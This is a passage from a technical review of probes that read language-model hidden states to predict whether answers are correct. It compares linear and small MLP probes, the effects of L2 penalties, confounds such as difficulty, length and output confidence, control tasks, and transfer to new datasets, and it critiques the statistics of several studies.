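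Training a probe on a random subset of neurons also reduces the number of features. In Vankadaru and colleagues' medical models, probes trained on 500 random neurons outperformed those trained on the whole layer. A stronger L2 penalty on the whole-layer probes might have closed that gap without discarding any neurons.

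## Small neural-network probes and when they beat linear ones

A probe with one hidden layer can use a feature whose meaning depends on another feature, which a linear probe cannot do because it gives each feature a fixed weight. But in most published comparisons on correctness and related labels, the hidden layer adds little, and sometimes it lowers the score on new data.

### What a hidden layer adds

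The two-layer probe, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), is

p = sigmoid(ReLU(hW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂).

Each hidden unit computes a linear readout from its own column of weights in W₁ and its bias in b₁, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. W₂ then takes a weighted sum of the units, and b₂ is added to it. With 4,096 inputs and 64 hidden units, W₁ has 262,144 weights, b₁ and W₂ have 64 numbers each, and b₂ is a single number. That makes 262,273 parameters, about 64 times as many as in a linear probe.

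Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, and its hidden state has two relevant features: x₁ is 1 if the model represents the statement as true, and x₂ is 1 if it answers "yes". If the model's representation is accurate, the answer is wrong when exactly one of the features is 1 (exclusive-or). A linear probe with weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b gives the two right cases scores of b and w₁ + w₂ + b, and the two wrong cases scores of w₁ + b and w₂ + b. Both pairs of scores have the same sum, so no threshold can have both right cases above it and both wrong cases below it. If the four cases are equally common, the AUROC is 0.5 whatever the weights.

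Two hidden units are enough to solve the problem, because ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) is 1 for wrong answers and 0 for right ones. If the second layer multiplies this sum by −10 and adds 5, the probe assigns right answers a probability of being correct of 0.993 and wrong answers 0.007.

Every linear probe is a special case of a two-layer MLP probe, because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. So if the MLP scores lower than a linear probe on new answers, its training either overfitted or failed to find good weights. The training problem is no longer convex, so the result can also depend on the random starting weights.

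An L2 penalty works differently here. Multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights w and its offset by a constant, and dividing its outgoing weight a by the same constant, leaves the probe's output unchanged. The penalty favours the version in which both sides are equally large, and its cost is then

(λ/2)(‖w‖² + a²) = λ|a|‖w‖.

This is proportional to the unit's overall strength, so it acts like an L1 penalty on whole hidden units. If strong enough, it switches off entire units. Adam and AdamW change the details, for the same reasons as with linear probes.

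### Grading answers inside a reasoning trace

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before their final answer, and often reach several intermediate answers. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict which of these intermediate answers are correct. They studied six open models on three sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K, MATH and the harder AIME) and one set of logic puzzles (KnowLogic).

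They split each trace into paragraphs and started a new chunk at each paragraph containing a phrase such as "wait", "double-check" or "alternatively". Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted the intermediate answer from each chunk and compared it with the true answer. They merged chunks without an answer into the nearest chunk that had one. The probe's input was the last layer's hidden state at each chunk's last token. No training set had more than 1,000 problems, but most had between 4,000 and 9,000 labelled answers because each trace has several chunks.

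In many of these sets, most answers were correct, so Zhang and colleagues weighted the cross-entropy:

loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ [wα yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)].

Here w is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones, and α is an adjustable factor. If 80% of answers are correct, w is 0.25, and with α = 1 both classes have equal total weight. But weighting distorts the probabilities, because it multiplies the ideal probe's odds by wα. In this example, an answer with an 80% chance of being right would score 0.5 with α = 1 and 0.75 with α = 3.

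For each model and dataset, the researchers tried all 216 combinations of three learning rates, eight values of α, three weight decays (0.001, 0.01 and 0.1) and three hidden sizes (0, 16 and 32). A hidden size of 0 means a linear probe. They stopped training early based on validation loss, then chose the probe with the smallest hidden size among the ten with the highest validation accuracy. They assigned chunks to the validation set at random, so chunks from the same problem could appear in both the training and validation sets. This overlap could lead to a poor choice of settings, but it doesn't inflate the test scores because the test problems were separate.

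Each cell gives the test accuracy in per cent, then the expected calibration error (ECE). The ECE is the average gap between the predicted probability and the share of correct answers, taken over groups of answers with similar predicted probabilities.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 77 / 0.05 | 80 / 0.03 | 85 / 0.10 | 62 / 0.07 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 91 / 0.03 | 89 / 0.07 | 75 / 0.10 | 67 / 0.03 |
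| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76 / 0.04 | 84 / 0.04 | 83 / 0.14 | 72 / 0.09 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 84 / 0.02 | 87 / 0.03 | 78 / 0.09 | 69 / 0.06 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 89 / 0.01 | 89 / 0.06 | 91 / 0.13 | 70 / 0.10 |
| QwQ-32B | 83 / 0.03 | 87 / 0.13 | 82 / 0.08 | 78 / 0.03 |

Accuracy is sometimes a poor measure of how well the probe works. For QwQ-32B on GSM8K, the probe accepted 99% of the correct answers with a precision of 83%, so it called almost everything correct. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on AIME, the precision and recall imply that only about 12% of the test answers were right. Calling every answer wrong would therefore have been about 88% accurate, compared with 85% for the probe. AUROC is more informative, and for R1-Distill-Llama-8B it was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH, 0.80 on AIME and 0.67 on KnowLogic.

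Calibration was good on most datasets, but six of the 24 calibration errors are 0.10 or higher, although Zhang and colleagues describe them as below 0.1. Four of the six are on AIME, where the test set had at most 30 problems. The search probably helped calibration by largely undoing the class weights. For 17 of the 20 probes with a reported share of correct answers, the chosen wα lies between 0.55 and 1.4, fairly close to the undistorted value of 1.

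The search chose a linear probe in 15 of the 24 cases, a probe with 16 hidden units in eight, and one with 32 in the remaining case. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that correctness is linearly encoded. However, their selection rule favoured linear probes, because it chose one whenever the ten combinations with the highest validation accuracy included any. A third of all combinations were linear, so if hidden size made no difference and the ranking were random, the top ten would include a linear probe about 98% of the time. In nine cases it included none, which suggests that the hidden layer did raise validation accuracy there. The size of the gain is unknown because they did not compare the best linear probe with the best MLP on the test sets.

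They also trained a probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which doesn't produce long reasoning traces. This probe did much worse on MATH than the one for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They suggest that training on long reasoning strengthens the signal. But Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave only one answer per problem, so its probe had at most 1,000 training examples, compared with 6,259 for the reasoning model.

The most practical result is early exit, in which Zhang and colleagues ran the probe on each intermediate answer of R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH and cut the trace at the first one that scored above a threshold. Without early exit, the model got 88.6% of the problems right. A threshold of 0.85 gave 88.2%, a loss of two problems out of about 500, with 24% fewer tokens, and 0.9 gave 88.6% with 19% fewer. Stopping after a fixed number of answers gave about 82.5% at a token count where the probe gave 87.4%.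 Using the method on new problems would require setting the threshold in advance and extracting the answers while the model is still writing. The search had chosen a linear probe for this model and dataset, so the saving does not seem to need a hidden layer.

### Direct comparisons with linear probes

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear and MLP probes to predict whether a model would solve a mathematics or coding problem from its hidden state before generation. They tuned the L2 penalty of the linear probes by cross-validation. Across 15 combinations of model, task and answering method, the MLP had a higher AUROC than the linear probe in three, tied in one and had a lower AUROC in 11. The MLP averaged 0.73 and the linear probe 0.77. In the worst case, a 3-billion-parameter coding model, the MLP scored 0.56 and the linear probe 0.91. The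 MLP could have represented the linear solution, so its training must have failed.

The MLP's largest gain over the linear probe was for GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, at its highest reasoning setting on mathematics, where AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.76. Lugoloobi and colleagues infer that the success signal is still present but less linearly separable when the model reasons for longer. The evidence for this is weak. At the medium setting, the MLP did slightly worse than the linear probe, 0.67 against 0.70. When the probes predicted the fraction of successful attempts on another set of mathematics problems, the MLP's rank correlation at the highest setting was only 0.11, compared with 0.40 for the linear probe. The model also solved 92% of the problems, which leaves few failures to learn from, and a third of the averaged AUROC comes from AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems.

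MLPs have a small and uncertain advantage over linear probes on medical questions. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, an L2-penalised MLP with 128 hidden units and early stopping had an average AUROC 0.037 higher than logistic regression. The two probes' confidence intervals overlapped in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and writing style. There may well be a small real gain, because non-overlap is a strict criterion and the average gain was positive in all four writing styles in an earlier version of the evaluation. But the gain may not come from nonlinearity, since early stopping alone could have given the MLP an advantage if the logistic probe's penalty was too weak.

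*MedProb* (2026), which probes models that answer questions about medical images, found no consistent gain from using an MLP instead of a linear probe. Average accuracy went from 81.3% to 80.9% in one model and from 81.4% to 81.6% in another. Macro-F1, which gives rare classes the same weight as common ones, fell from 85.9% to 81.1% in the first model and from 82.3% to 71.3% in the second. The MLP apparently did worse on the rarer classes, which accuracy alone doesn't show.

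### Two probes near chance

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) used linear and small neural-network probes as baselines for a different method. They labelled individual reasoning steps of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as correct or incorrect on Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K problems, and discarded all steps after the first mistake. The probes' input was the hidden state averaged over a step's tokens.

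The MLP search covered all 32 layers, four hidden sizes from 16 to 128, three learning rates and five weight decays from 0.00001 to 0.1. The table gives the AUROCs and the selected settings.

| Steps | Incorrect steps | Logistic probe | MLP | MLP layer | Hidden units | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.2% | 0.529 | 0.536 | 0 | 16 | 0.1 |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 0.542 | 0.544 | 12 | 16 | 0.1 |
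| GSM8K | 6.6% | 0.559 | 0.560 | 0 | 128 | 0.00001 |

The MLP's AUROC is at most 0.007 higher than the linear probe's, a difference far too small to be meaningful. The Boolean test set has only about 50 incorrect steps, which gives the AUROC a standard error of about 0.04. For two of the three tasks, the search selected layer 0, the token embeddings, for both kinds of probe. An average of token embeddings reflects which tokens a step contains but not their order, so these probes could hardly have checked a calculation.

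The signal was present in the model. Zhao and colleagues' method, which classifies steps by the structure of the computation that produced them, reached AUROCs of 0.76, 0.92 and 0.70. On arithmetic, even a simple score computed from the model's output at the final token reached 0.76. The probe's hidden layer could not make up for an uninformative input or a poor fit.

The selected weight decays lie at opposite ends of the grid, and the scores are too close to chance to show which setting is good. At the arithmetic probe's learning rate of 0.00001, a decay of 0.1 applied as in AdamW would have shrunk the weights by only about 1% over 10,000 updates. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tuned linear and neural-network probes for detecting false statements on about 153,000 transcripts, and selected zero weight decay for all of them.

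### Whether the probe has learned the task itself

Even when an MLP beats a linear probe, its accuracy is weaker evidence of what the language model represents. In the yes-or-no example, the model may represent the truth of the statement and its own answer without comparing them. The two-layer probe makes the comparison itself, so its success does not show that the model represents correctness.

In a model trained on Othello moves, researchers could at first read the colour of the piece on each square only with nonlinear probes. A linear probe later worked when the labels instead distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's. A piece's colour is the exclusive-or of whether it belongs to the current player and whose turn it is, and the nonlinear probe had been combining the two.

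In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes on activations from ELMo, an earlier language model, to predict each word's part of speech from 45 categories. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random category that stayed the same in every sentence. Nothing in the language model encodes these categories, so a probe can only learn them by recognising the word and memorising its category. They defined *selectivity* as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

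| Part-of-speech probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units, dropout of 0.4 | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The MLP with 1,000 hidden units was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task, but 21.6 points better at memorising random categories. Cutting it to 10 units barely reduced its accuracy on the real task and made memorisation much harder. Dropout, which sets random inputs and hidden units to zero during training, did not help here.

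Weight decay mattered more in a second task, predicting which other word in the sentence each word depends on. A decay of 0.1 raised the selectivity of a one-hidden-layer MLP from −0.7 to 6.2 but lowered its accuracy from 92.3% to 90.5%. Hewitt and Liang also varied the maximum number of training steps from 100,000 down to 1,500. Early stopping hardly affected selectivity on the part-of-speech task but improved it for the MLPs on the dependency task. No setting worked in every case, and finding a selective MLP required searching over settings.

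Hidden layers also helped on the dependency task. An MLP with two hidden layers, tuned for selectivity, reached 92.8%, compared with 91.0% for the best simpler probe, which used products of the two words' features. Hewitt and Liang conclude that some of the information about sentence structure is not available to the simpler probe.

The control task shows why a good score on held-out sentences does not answer the objection. The same words occur in the training and test sentences, so a probe that has memorised each word's category is also right on the test set. This memorisation is not overfitting in the usual sense, and tuning a penalty on validation accuracy does not select against it. Shuffling the labels of individual examples, as Azaria and Mitchell did, tests whether a probe can fit noise, but not whether it can exploit a regularity such as a fixed category for each word.

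Later papers disputed what selectivity measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the ideal solution to a control task is pure memorisation, which makes the task unlike real language, where a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that prompts the language model. The probe reached 74.5% on a part-of-speech control task, which would make it the least selective in the study, but another test indicated the opposite. The paper questions whether success on random labels must come from the probe alone. Selectivity is therefore useful for comparing similar probes on the same activations, but it is not an absolute measure of what a model represents.

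### Control tasks for correctness, and the case for judging by results

A control task for correctness needs something to replace the repeated word. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses the position in a chain of thought. Its probes predict whether patching a hidden state into another run of the model leads to success, which happens more often with states from earlier positions. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label, so a probe can solve it only by recognising the position. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this second control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they separate successes from failures at the same position. The same design would suit pooled question sets, with the dataset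 or topic in place of the position.

A control task that assigns a random label to each question would not work if the experimenter splits the data by question. The labels on training questions give no information about the labels on new ones, so every probe, however flexible, would score about 0.5. Splitting by question already prevents a probe from raising its score by memorising questions, but a probe could still raise it by recognising topics.

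A probe that compares a model's answer with its representation of the truth is useful for detecting wrong answers even if the model never makes that comparison. For this purpose, the relevant measures are the probe's score on answers to new questions and, if the user relies on its probabilities, its calibration. Choosing the hidden size for selectivity would be a mistake here if it lowered that score. Whether the model or the probe combines the features matters for the claim that the model represents correctness. A linear probe is better evidence for that claim, although both linear and nonlinear probes can pick up something that merely accompanies correctness in the labels.

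An MLP probe usually needs more labelled answers than a linear probe, and labelled answers are scarce. The extra computation is too small to be a reason to prefer a linear probe, since the MLP's 262,273 weights are negligible beside the language model's several billion. In a fair comparison, the linear probe is tuned, the MLP is trained from several random starting points, and both are tested on the same held-out questions.

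## Whether the probe reads correctness, confidence or difficulty

A probe can rank new answers well without reading correctness, because other properties correlate with correctness. If a model usually fails long questions, a probe that reads only length will give most wrong answers lower scores. Testing the probe on held-out answers does not reveal this, because length predicts correctness in the held-out questions too.

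### What else can predict a right answer

Researchers have mostly tested four things a probe might read instead of correctness. *Output confidence* is how much probability the model gives to the tokens it writes. *Difficulty* is how often the model fails questions of a given kind. *Topic* includes the dataset a question comes from, which alone gave AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.77 in Vankadaru and colleagues' medical models. *Length* can mean the length of the question or the answer.

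Whether these alternatives matter depends on what the probe is for. A probe that reads difficulty can still flag unreliable answers, although a simpler measure might do so equally well. But such a probe cannot pick the best of several answers to one question, and its success does not show that the model represents whether an answer is right.

Four controls are common, and each leaves something open.

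| Control | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Train a baseline on the alternative alone | How well the alternative predicts correctness by itself | Alternatives that nobody measured |
| Remove the alternative's linear effect from every feature | Whether the probe still works without it | Nonlinear traces, and other alternatives |
| Compare right and wrong answers to the same question | Whether the probe reads more than the question | Anything that differs between answers, such as confidence or length |
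| Keep all answers to a question on one side of the split | That the probe has not memorised the test questions | All four alternatives |

### Why a stronger penalty does not help

An L2 penalty suppresses chance patterns, which change from one sample of answers to the next. It doesn't remove confounds, because they are real patterns in the data. For example, if long questions are harder for the model, length predicts correctness in every sample, and adding more training answers only makes the relationship clearer.

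A stronger penalty can make the probe depend more on the confound, because it shrinks the probe's weights less along directions where the activations vary a lot. Suppose the confound in a linear-regression probe is length, and the activations vary with length along a direction with σ = 1 and a correlation of 0.3 with the label. They vary with correctness along a separate, uncorrelated direction with σ = 0.1 and a correlation of 0.4. Without a penalty, the correctness direction supplies 64% of the variance in the probe's score. Its share falls to 31% with λ/n = 0.01 and to less than 2% with λ/n = 0.1. The penalty would suppress the confound only if the activations varied less along the length direction than along the correctness direction.

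Tuning λ doesn't help either, because length predicts correctness in the validation answers too.

### Baselines that see only the question

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared correctness probes with four classifiers that had no access to hidden states. The first used the words of the question, and the second used numerical features of its text, such as length. The third added the question's subject area, and the fourth also added its intended difficulty category. Kazei measured how much more accurate the probe was than the best of the four.

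Kazei designed the test questions to separate correctness from the date of the events they ask about. If every easy question concerns events before the end of a model's training data and every hard one concerns later events, a probe can succeed by recognising recent years. The test therefore includes 153 obscure questions about earlier facts, such as who won Best Actor at the 1968 Academy Awards. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, got 62% of the well-known questions right, 33% of the obscure ones and 20% of those about later events.

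Hidden states added little for this model. They raised accuracy by 2.4 percentage points on all 784 questions and by 3.0 points on those about earlier facts. On the obscure questions, however, the probe did 2.5 points worse than the best baseline. These differences are within the variation between cross-validation folds. The probes used only 16 principal components, so they could have missed a signal in a low-variance direction, although Kazei also tried up to 64.

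For Llama 3.2 3B, by contrast, the probe beat the best question-only classifier by 21 to 25 points on samples of TriviaQA and PopQA, another set of factual questions. About 83% of that lead remained when Kazei left refusals out of the evaluation, so most of it did not come from detecting questions that the model would decline to answer.

Even this large lead does not show that the probe reads the correctness of a particular answer. The probe used the hidden state from before the model had written anything, so it could only read how the model had processed the question. It may read the model's familiarity with the person or thing asked about, which the words alone don't reveal. That would be a measure of how difficult the question is for this particular model.

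### Removing the effect of length

Instead of comparing the probe with a baseline, an experimenter can remove the alternative from the hidden states. For each feature hⱼ, a linear regression on the training data predicts its value from the question's length L, and the experimenter subtracts the prediction:

h′ⱼ = hⱼ − (aⱼ + bⱼL).

The probe then trains on what remains. As with standardising, the experimenter applies the same aⱼ and bⱼ to the test data.

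In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) used a probe to predict, before the model wrote any code, whether its program would pass the tests. Qwen3-4B-Instruct made one attempt at each of 444 programming tasks and passed 40% of them. An L2-penalised logistic probe on the last token of the prompt reached an AUROC of 0.881. Prompt length alone gave 0.657, and the probe still reached 0.842 after Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length.

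This rules out prompt length as the main explanation. Subtracting the linear effect of length can leave nonlinear traces of it in the hidden states, but three nonlinear classifiers trained on length alone reached only 0.642 to 0.657. So even a probe that recovered length exactly would fall far short of 0.842.

Difficulty remains a strong alternative explanation for the probe's accuracy. The tasks came in easy, medium and hard tiers, and Di Cicco did not include the tier in the baseline. Each program also had a limit of 1,024 tokens, so the probe may partly predict which tasks need long programs. The experiment shows that the model's state contains a good forecast of success on a task. This forecast is useful for deciding when to call a stronger model, but a probe that reads only the prompt cannot choose between two programs for the same task.

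Di Cicco's margin of ±0.008 understates the uncertainty, because it measures the variation between 50 random splits of the same tasks. For a new sample of 444 tasks, the standard error would be about 0.02. The setting selected most often, C = 0.001, was also the strongest penalty in the search, so the best penalty may be stronger still. The probe's lead over the length baseline is much too large for either issue to matter.

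### Controlling for output confidence

A model's output probabilities come from its last hidden state, so a probe can easily pick up confidence. To test whether it reads anything more, an experimenter can use a partial correlation, which measures how strongly two quantities are related after accounting for a third. If s is the probe's score, ℓ the quantity it predicts and c the model's uncertainty, then

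ρ(s, ℓ | c) = (ρₛₗ − ρₛ꜀ρₗ꜀) / √((1 − ρₛ꜀²)(1 − ρₗ꜀²)).

Here ρₛₗ is the ordinary correlation between score and target, and ρₛ꜀ and ρₗ꜀ are their respective correlations with uncertainty. If ρₛₗ is 0.5 and both ρₛ꜀ and ρₗ꜀ are 0.6, the partial correlation is only 0.22.

*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) applied this control to token loss, which is high when the model gives the actual next token a low probability. In the smallest GPT-2 model (124 million parameters), the rank correlation between a linear probe's score and the loss on Wikipedia text was 0.514. Controlling for the probability of the most likely token and the size of the hidden state reduced it to 0.289. A repeat at a different layer with 20 random starting points gave 0.282.

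The correlation depends on which confidence measure is used as a control. When Carmichael also controlled for entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens, the correlation fell to 0.211. Entropy is a natural control because it equals the loss the model should expect if its probabilities are accurate. A small neural network trained to predict the loss from the last layer was a stricter control than the two original measures alone, and reduced the correlation to 0.140. Controlling only for the top token's probability would have made the probe look more independent of the output than it was.

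Across 14 models, the two original controls reduced the correlation by an average of 60% (range 44% to 76%). This does not mean that confidence makes up 60% of the signal in a correctness probe, because token loss depends only on the output probabilities and the actual next token, whereas an answer can be wrong even if every token in it was highly probable.

Carmichael also measured how many errors the probe caught that confidence missed. For GPT-2, an error was a token with above-median loss. When each method flagged 20% of tokens, the probe alone caught 14.9% of all errors. Replacing the probe with random flagging would have lowered that share to 13.0%, so the probe's advantage over chance was 1.9 percentage points.

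On three question-answering datasets, the same kind of probe detected 10.9% to 13.4% of the errors that confidence missed in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset. Carmichael did not calculate the random rate for these datasets, so the figures could be close to chance. On fluent falsehoods from TruthfulQA, the probe's AUROC was between 0.499 and 0.568.

For factual questions, confidence and correctness may be hard to separate even in principle. Teplica and colleagues trained probes to predict how often a model answers a question correctly. They then blanked out the subject of a question and restored the original hidden states one place at a time. Restorations that brought back the correct answer mostly brought back the probe's confidence too. The two effects differed when the answer appeared in the question. For "What is the owner of Google Street View?", restoring the hidden state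 at "Google" raised the probe's confidence but made the correct answer less likely.

### Comparing answers to the same question

Difficulty, topic and question length cannot explain why a probe gives two answers to the same question different scores. An ordinary AUROC hardly tests whether a probe can separate right from wrong answers to the same question, because it mostly compares answers to different questions. If a model gives two right and two wrong answers to each of 500 questions, the AUROC compares a million pairs of right and wrong answers, of which only 2,000, or 0.2%, come from the same question. A probe that uses only the question scores exactly 0.5 on same-question pairs, but its overall AUROC can be high if the share of right answers varies between questions.

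Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, made both comparisons with Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter looped model that runs its 48 layers four times for each token. The model received facts and rules and had to label a statement true, false or unknown. Kirin sampled four answers per question and kept all answers to a question on the same side of the train-test split. In earlier work on this model, Kirin had split rows at random even when several came from the same item, which inflated the results.

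Kirin's earlier tests used all the text before the final-answer line, but 56% of the readable answers in one set had stated the correct conclusion by then, so the probe could have been checking a stated answer instead of predicting one. The new test used only the first 48 tokens and excluded answers that had already reached a conclusion.

On the first set of 599 questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence, but the depth of the required proof and the length of the prompt alone gave 0.686. Kirin had checked these difficulty measures only after seeing the probe's result, so the analysis of difficulty on a second set of 1,164 questions was planned in advance. The table gives the AUROCs on the second set.

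| Baseline | Baseline alone | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain from hidden states (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | 0.530 | 0.683 | 0.683 | 0.153 (0.047 to 0.259) |
| Token confidence and question features | 0.681 | 0.683 | 0.734 | 0.053 (−0.006 to 0.109) |

Adding six question features to the baseline cut the probe's gain over it by about two-thirds and left that gain statistically uncertain. The expanded baseline was hard to beat because one of the added features identified the correct option, which nobody would know for a new question.

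The two rows also differ in how Kirin combined the features. The older method applied principal component analysis to the 24,576 hidden-state features and the few baseline features together. This left the baseline features with almost no influence, and the combined probe scored the same as a probe on hidden states alone. In the second row, Kirin compressed only the hidden states and added the baseline features afterwards. A strong L2 penalty on all the features can also reduce the influence of a small set of baseline features, so an experimenter should check that the combined probe still uses them.

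In 73 held-out pairs of a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time (95% interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline. This is good evidence that the probe reads more than question difficulty, although it covers only the 43 held-out questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong.

The probe may be reading how quickly an answer reaches its conclusion. In 185 of these 237 pairs, the wrong answer reached its conclusion first. The probe picked the right answer in 76% of those pairs, but in only 52% of the others. The difference between right and wrong answers was also visible in the text. A simple classifier based on the words in the same 48 tokens picked the right answer in 75% of the held-out pairs, about as often as the probe.

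The within-question signal may also be specific to this task and model. The probe picked the right answer in 53% of 253 pairs on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, and in 57% of 102 logic pairs on a related Ouro model. Both intervals include chance.

The GSM8K labels in earlier tests were misleading because many of the "errors" were solutions cut off by the token limit. With a limit of 224 tokens, 61% of the answers counted as correct. With 448 tokens, 94% of the solutions with a readable final answer were correct. A probe could therefore have scored well in the earlier tests by predicting solution length.

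### A direction from fifty questions

The same comparison can also be built into the training of a probe. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, used multiple-choice questions and recorded a hidden state after each option. For each of 50 questions they calculated

dᵢ = h(question, right option) − average of h(question, wrong option),

after scaling all hidden states to the same length. They then averaged these differences. Anything that the question contributes equally to all its options cancels in the subtraction. The result is a difference-of-means direction.

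The direction for Qwen-2.5-1.5B had an AUROC of 0.693 on 1,999 question-option pairs from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The probability that the model gave each option had an AUROC of 0.578. Nearly every question contributed one right and three wrong options, so a score that depended only on the question would have an AUROC of almost exactly 0.5. Difficulty, topic and question length therefore cannot explain the result.

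Armstrong and colleagues also report that the right option scored higher than all three wrong ones on 69.3% of questions, against 33.3% expected by chance. The 69.3% looks like a mislabelled AUROC. Chance would be 25% with four options, and in their main results the right option scored highest along the direction on 61.1% of questions, which is still well above the 41.0% for the model's own probabilities.

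The choice of negative examples strongly affected what the direction captured. Subtracting the hidden state for an empty answer, instead of those for wrong options, gave a direction that was far more consistent from question to question. But that direction mostly captured whether an answer was present, and it chose the right option only 35.1% of the time.

However, the labels are for options written by examiners, not the model's own answers. The direction could measure how well an option fits the question, which often correlates with correctness. Armstrong and colleagues also used the direction to choose among five answers the model generated for each TriviaQA question. Accuracy was 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answer and 46.7% for choosing a correct answer whenever one was available. They attribute the failure to the longer, more varied wording of generated answers.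 The model's own mistakes may also be harder to detect than an examiner's wrong options.

### Detecting an error without predicting the answer

A probe may also detect a cause of wrong answers instead of the wrong answers themselves. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models multi-step arithmetic problems with the result of an earlier step already in the prompt. Each problem had two versions, one with the correct result and one with an error, such as a value one too large. Because both versions contain the same problem, difficulty cannot explain how a probe tells them apart.

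The probes detected the errors with AUROCs above 0.98 in all five model settings. The best of several measures of output confidence reached AUROCs between 0.574 and 0.694, depending on the model. When asked for a confidence score, the models mostly gave values at either extreme, and were wrong about equally often at both.

The probes may still have relied partly on surface cues. At the input layer, the probe's AUROC was 0.5 because the last token is the same in both versions. The AUROC rose by about 0.4 after a single layer, which seems too early for the model to have checked a multi-step calculation. The problems came from 12 templates with fixed sets of numbers, so the correct results may have been easy to recognise. Goel and colleagues tested for cues specific to one kind of error by leaving each kind out of the training data in turn, and the AUROC on the missing kind stayed above 0.91.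 But a probe that relied on a more general cue, such as an unusual number, could also score well on that test.

The same probes could not predict whether an error in the prompt would lead to a wrong final answer. Their AUROCs on prompts with errors were 0.47 to 0.53. A failure here was a problem that the model solved when given the correct intermediate result but not when given the wrong one.

These figures are imprecise. The reported accuracies suggest about 86 problems per model, and no model solved more than about 27 of them in the version without an error. Only the problems a model solved in that version could count as failures, so the standard errors are probably 0.05 or more. The probes were also trained to give every prompt with an error a high score, whether the error was harmful or harmless. The result shows that a probe that detects errors in the prompt predicts wrong answers poorly.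 A probe trained directly on the failures might do better.

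## How probes fare on new datasets, and what regularisation can repair

A correctness probe can score well on held-out answers from its own dataset and badly on another. One possible cause is *sampling error*, where the probe has fitted chance patterns in a limited number of training answers. Another is *distribution shift*, where a feature with a real association with correctness in the training dataset relates to it differently in the new one. An L2 penalty reduces sampling error. It can help or hurt under distribution shift, because it shrinks weights according to how much the activations vary along each direction, whether or not that direction is useful on other datasets.

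### Telling the two errors apart

Training a probe on more answers from the same dataset reduces sampling error but not distribution shift. If the probe's score on a new dataset stays low no matter how many answers it is trained on, sampling error is not the cause.

*Grounding Probes* (2026) shows both errors in one experiment. Its probes read the hidden states of "observer" models, which process text that other models wrote, and predict whether the text contains hallucinations. With C at its default value of 1, their AUROC on RAGTruth, a set of responses based on source documents, was 0.087 to 0.202 higher on the training data than on the test data. Keeping only 512 principal components reduced this gap to between 0.009 and 0.013. Tuning C closed most of the original gap without discarding any components.

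That left little overfitting, but the probes still transferred unevenly to HaluEval, another dataset. They reached AUROCs of 0.837 to 0.943 on question answering, 0.682 to 0.804 on dialogue and 0.643 to 0.704 on summaries. RAGTruth contains no dialogue, which may explain the weaker dialogue scores. It does contain summaries, yet the probes scored 0.10 to 0.17 lower on HaluEval's summaries than on RAGTruth's.

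A probe may score lower on a new dataset because it relies on the wrong features or because the new dataset is harder. The best comparison is with a probe trained on the new dataset. If that probe also scores low, the correctness signal may be weak or absent there. If it scores high, the difference between the two probes' scores is the performance lost in transfer.

### A loud cue and a quiet signal

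A penalty can make transfer worse. For example, suppose a linear-regression probe has two uncorrelated features. One is a genuine correctness signal with a variance of 0.01, and the other is a formatting cue, such as whether the answer is short, with a variance of 1. In the training dataset, the signal has a correlation of 0.5 with correctness, and the cue has a correlation of 0.3.

A ridge penalty multiplies each weight by σ²/(σ² + λ/n). At λ/n = 0.1, this reduces the signal's weight to 0.01/0.11, or 9%, of its original value and the cue's to 1/1.1, or 91%. The table shows the resulting AUROCs, assuming that half the answers are correct, the features are Gaussian within each class, and the training set is large enough to make sampling error negligible.

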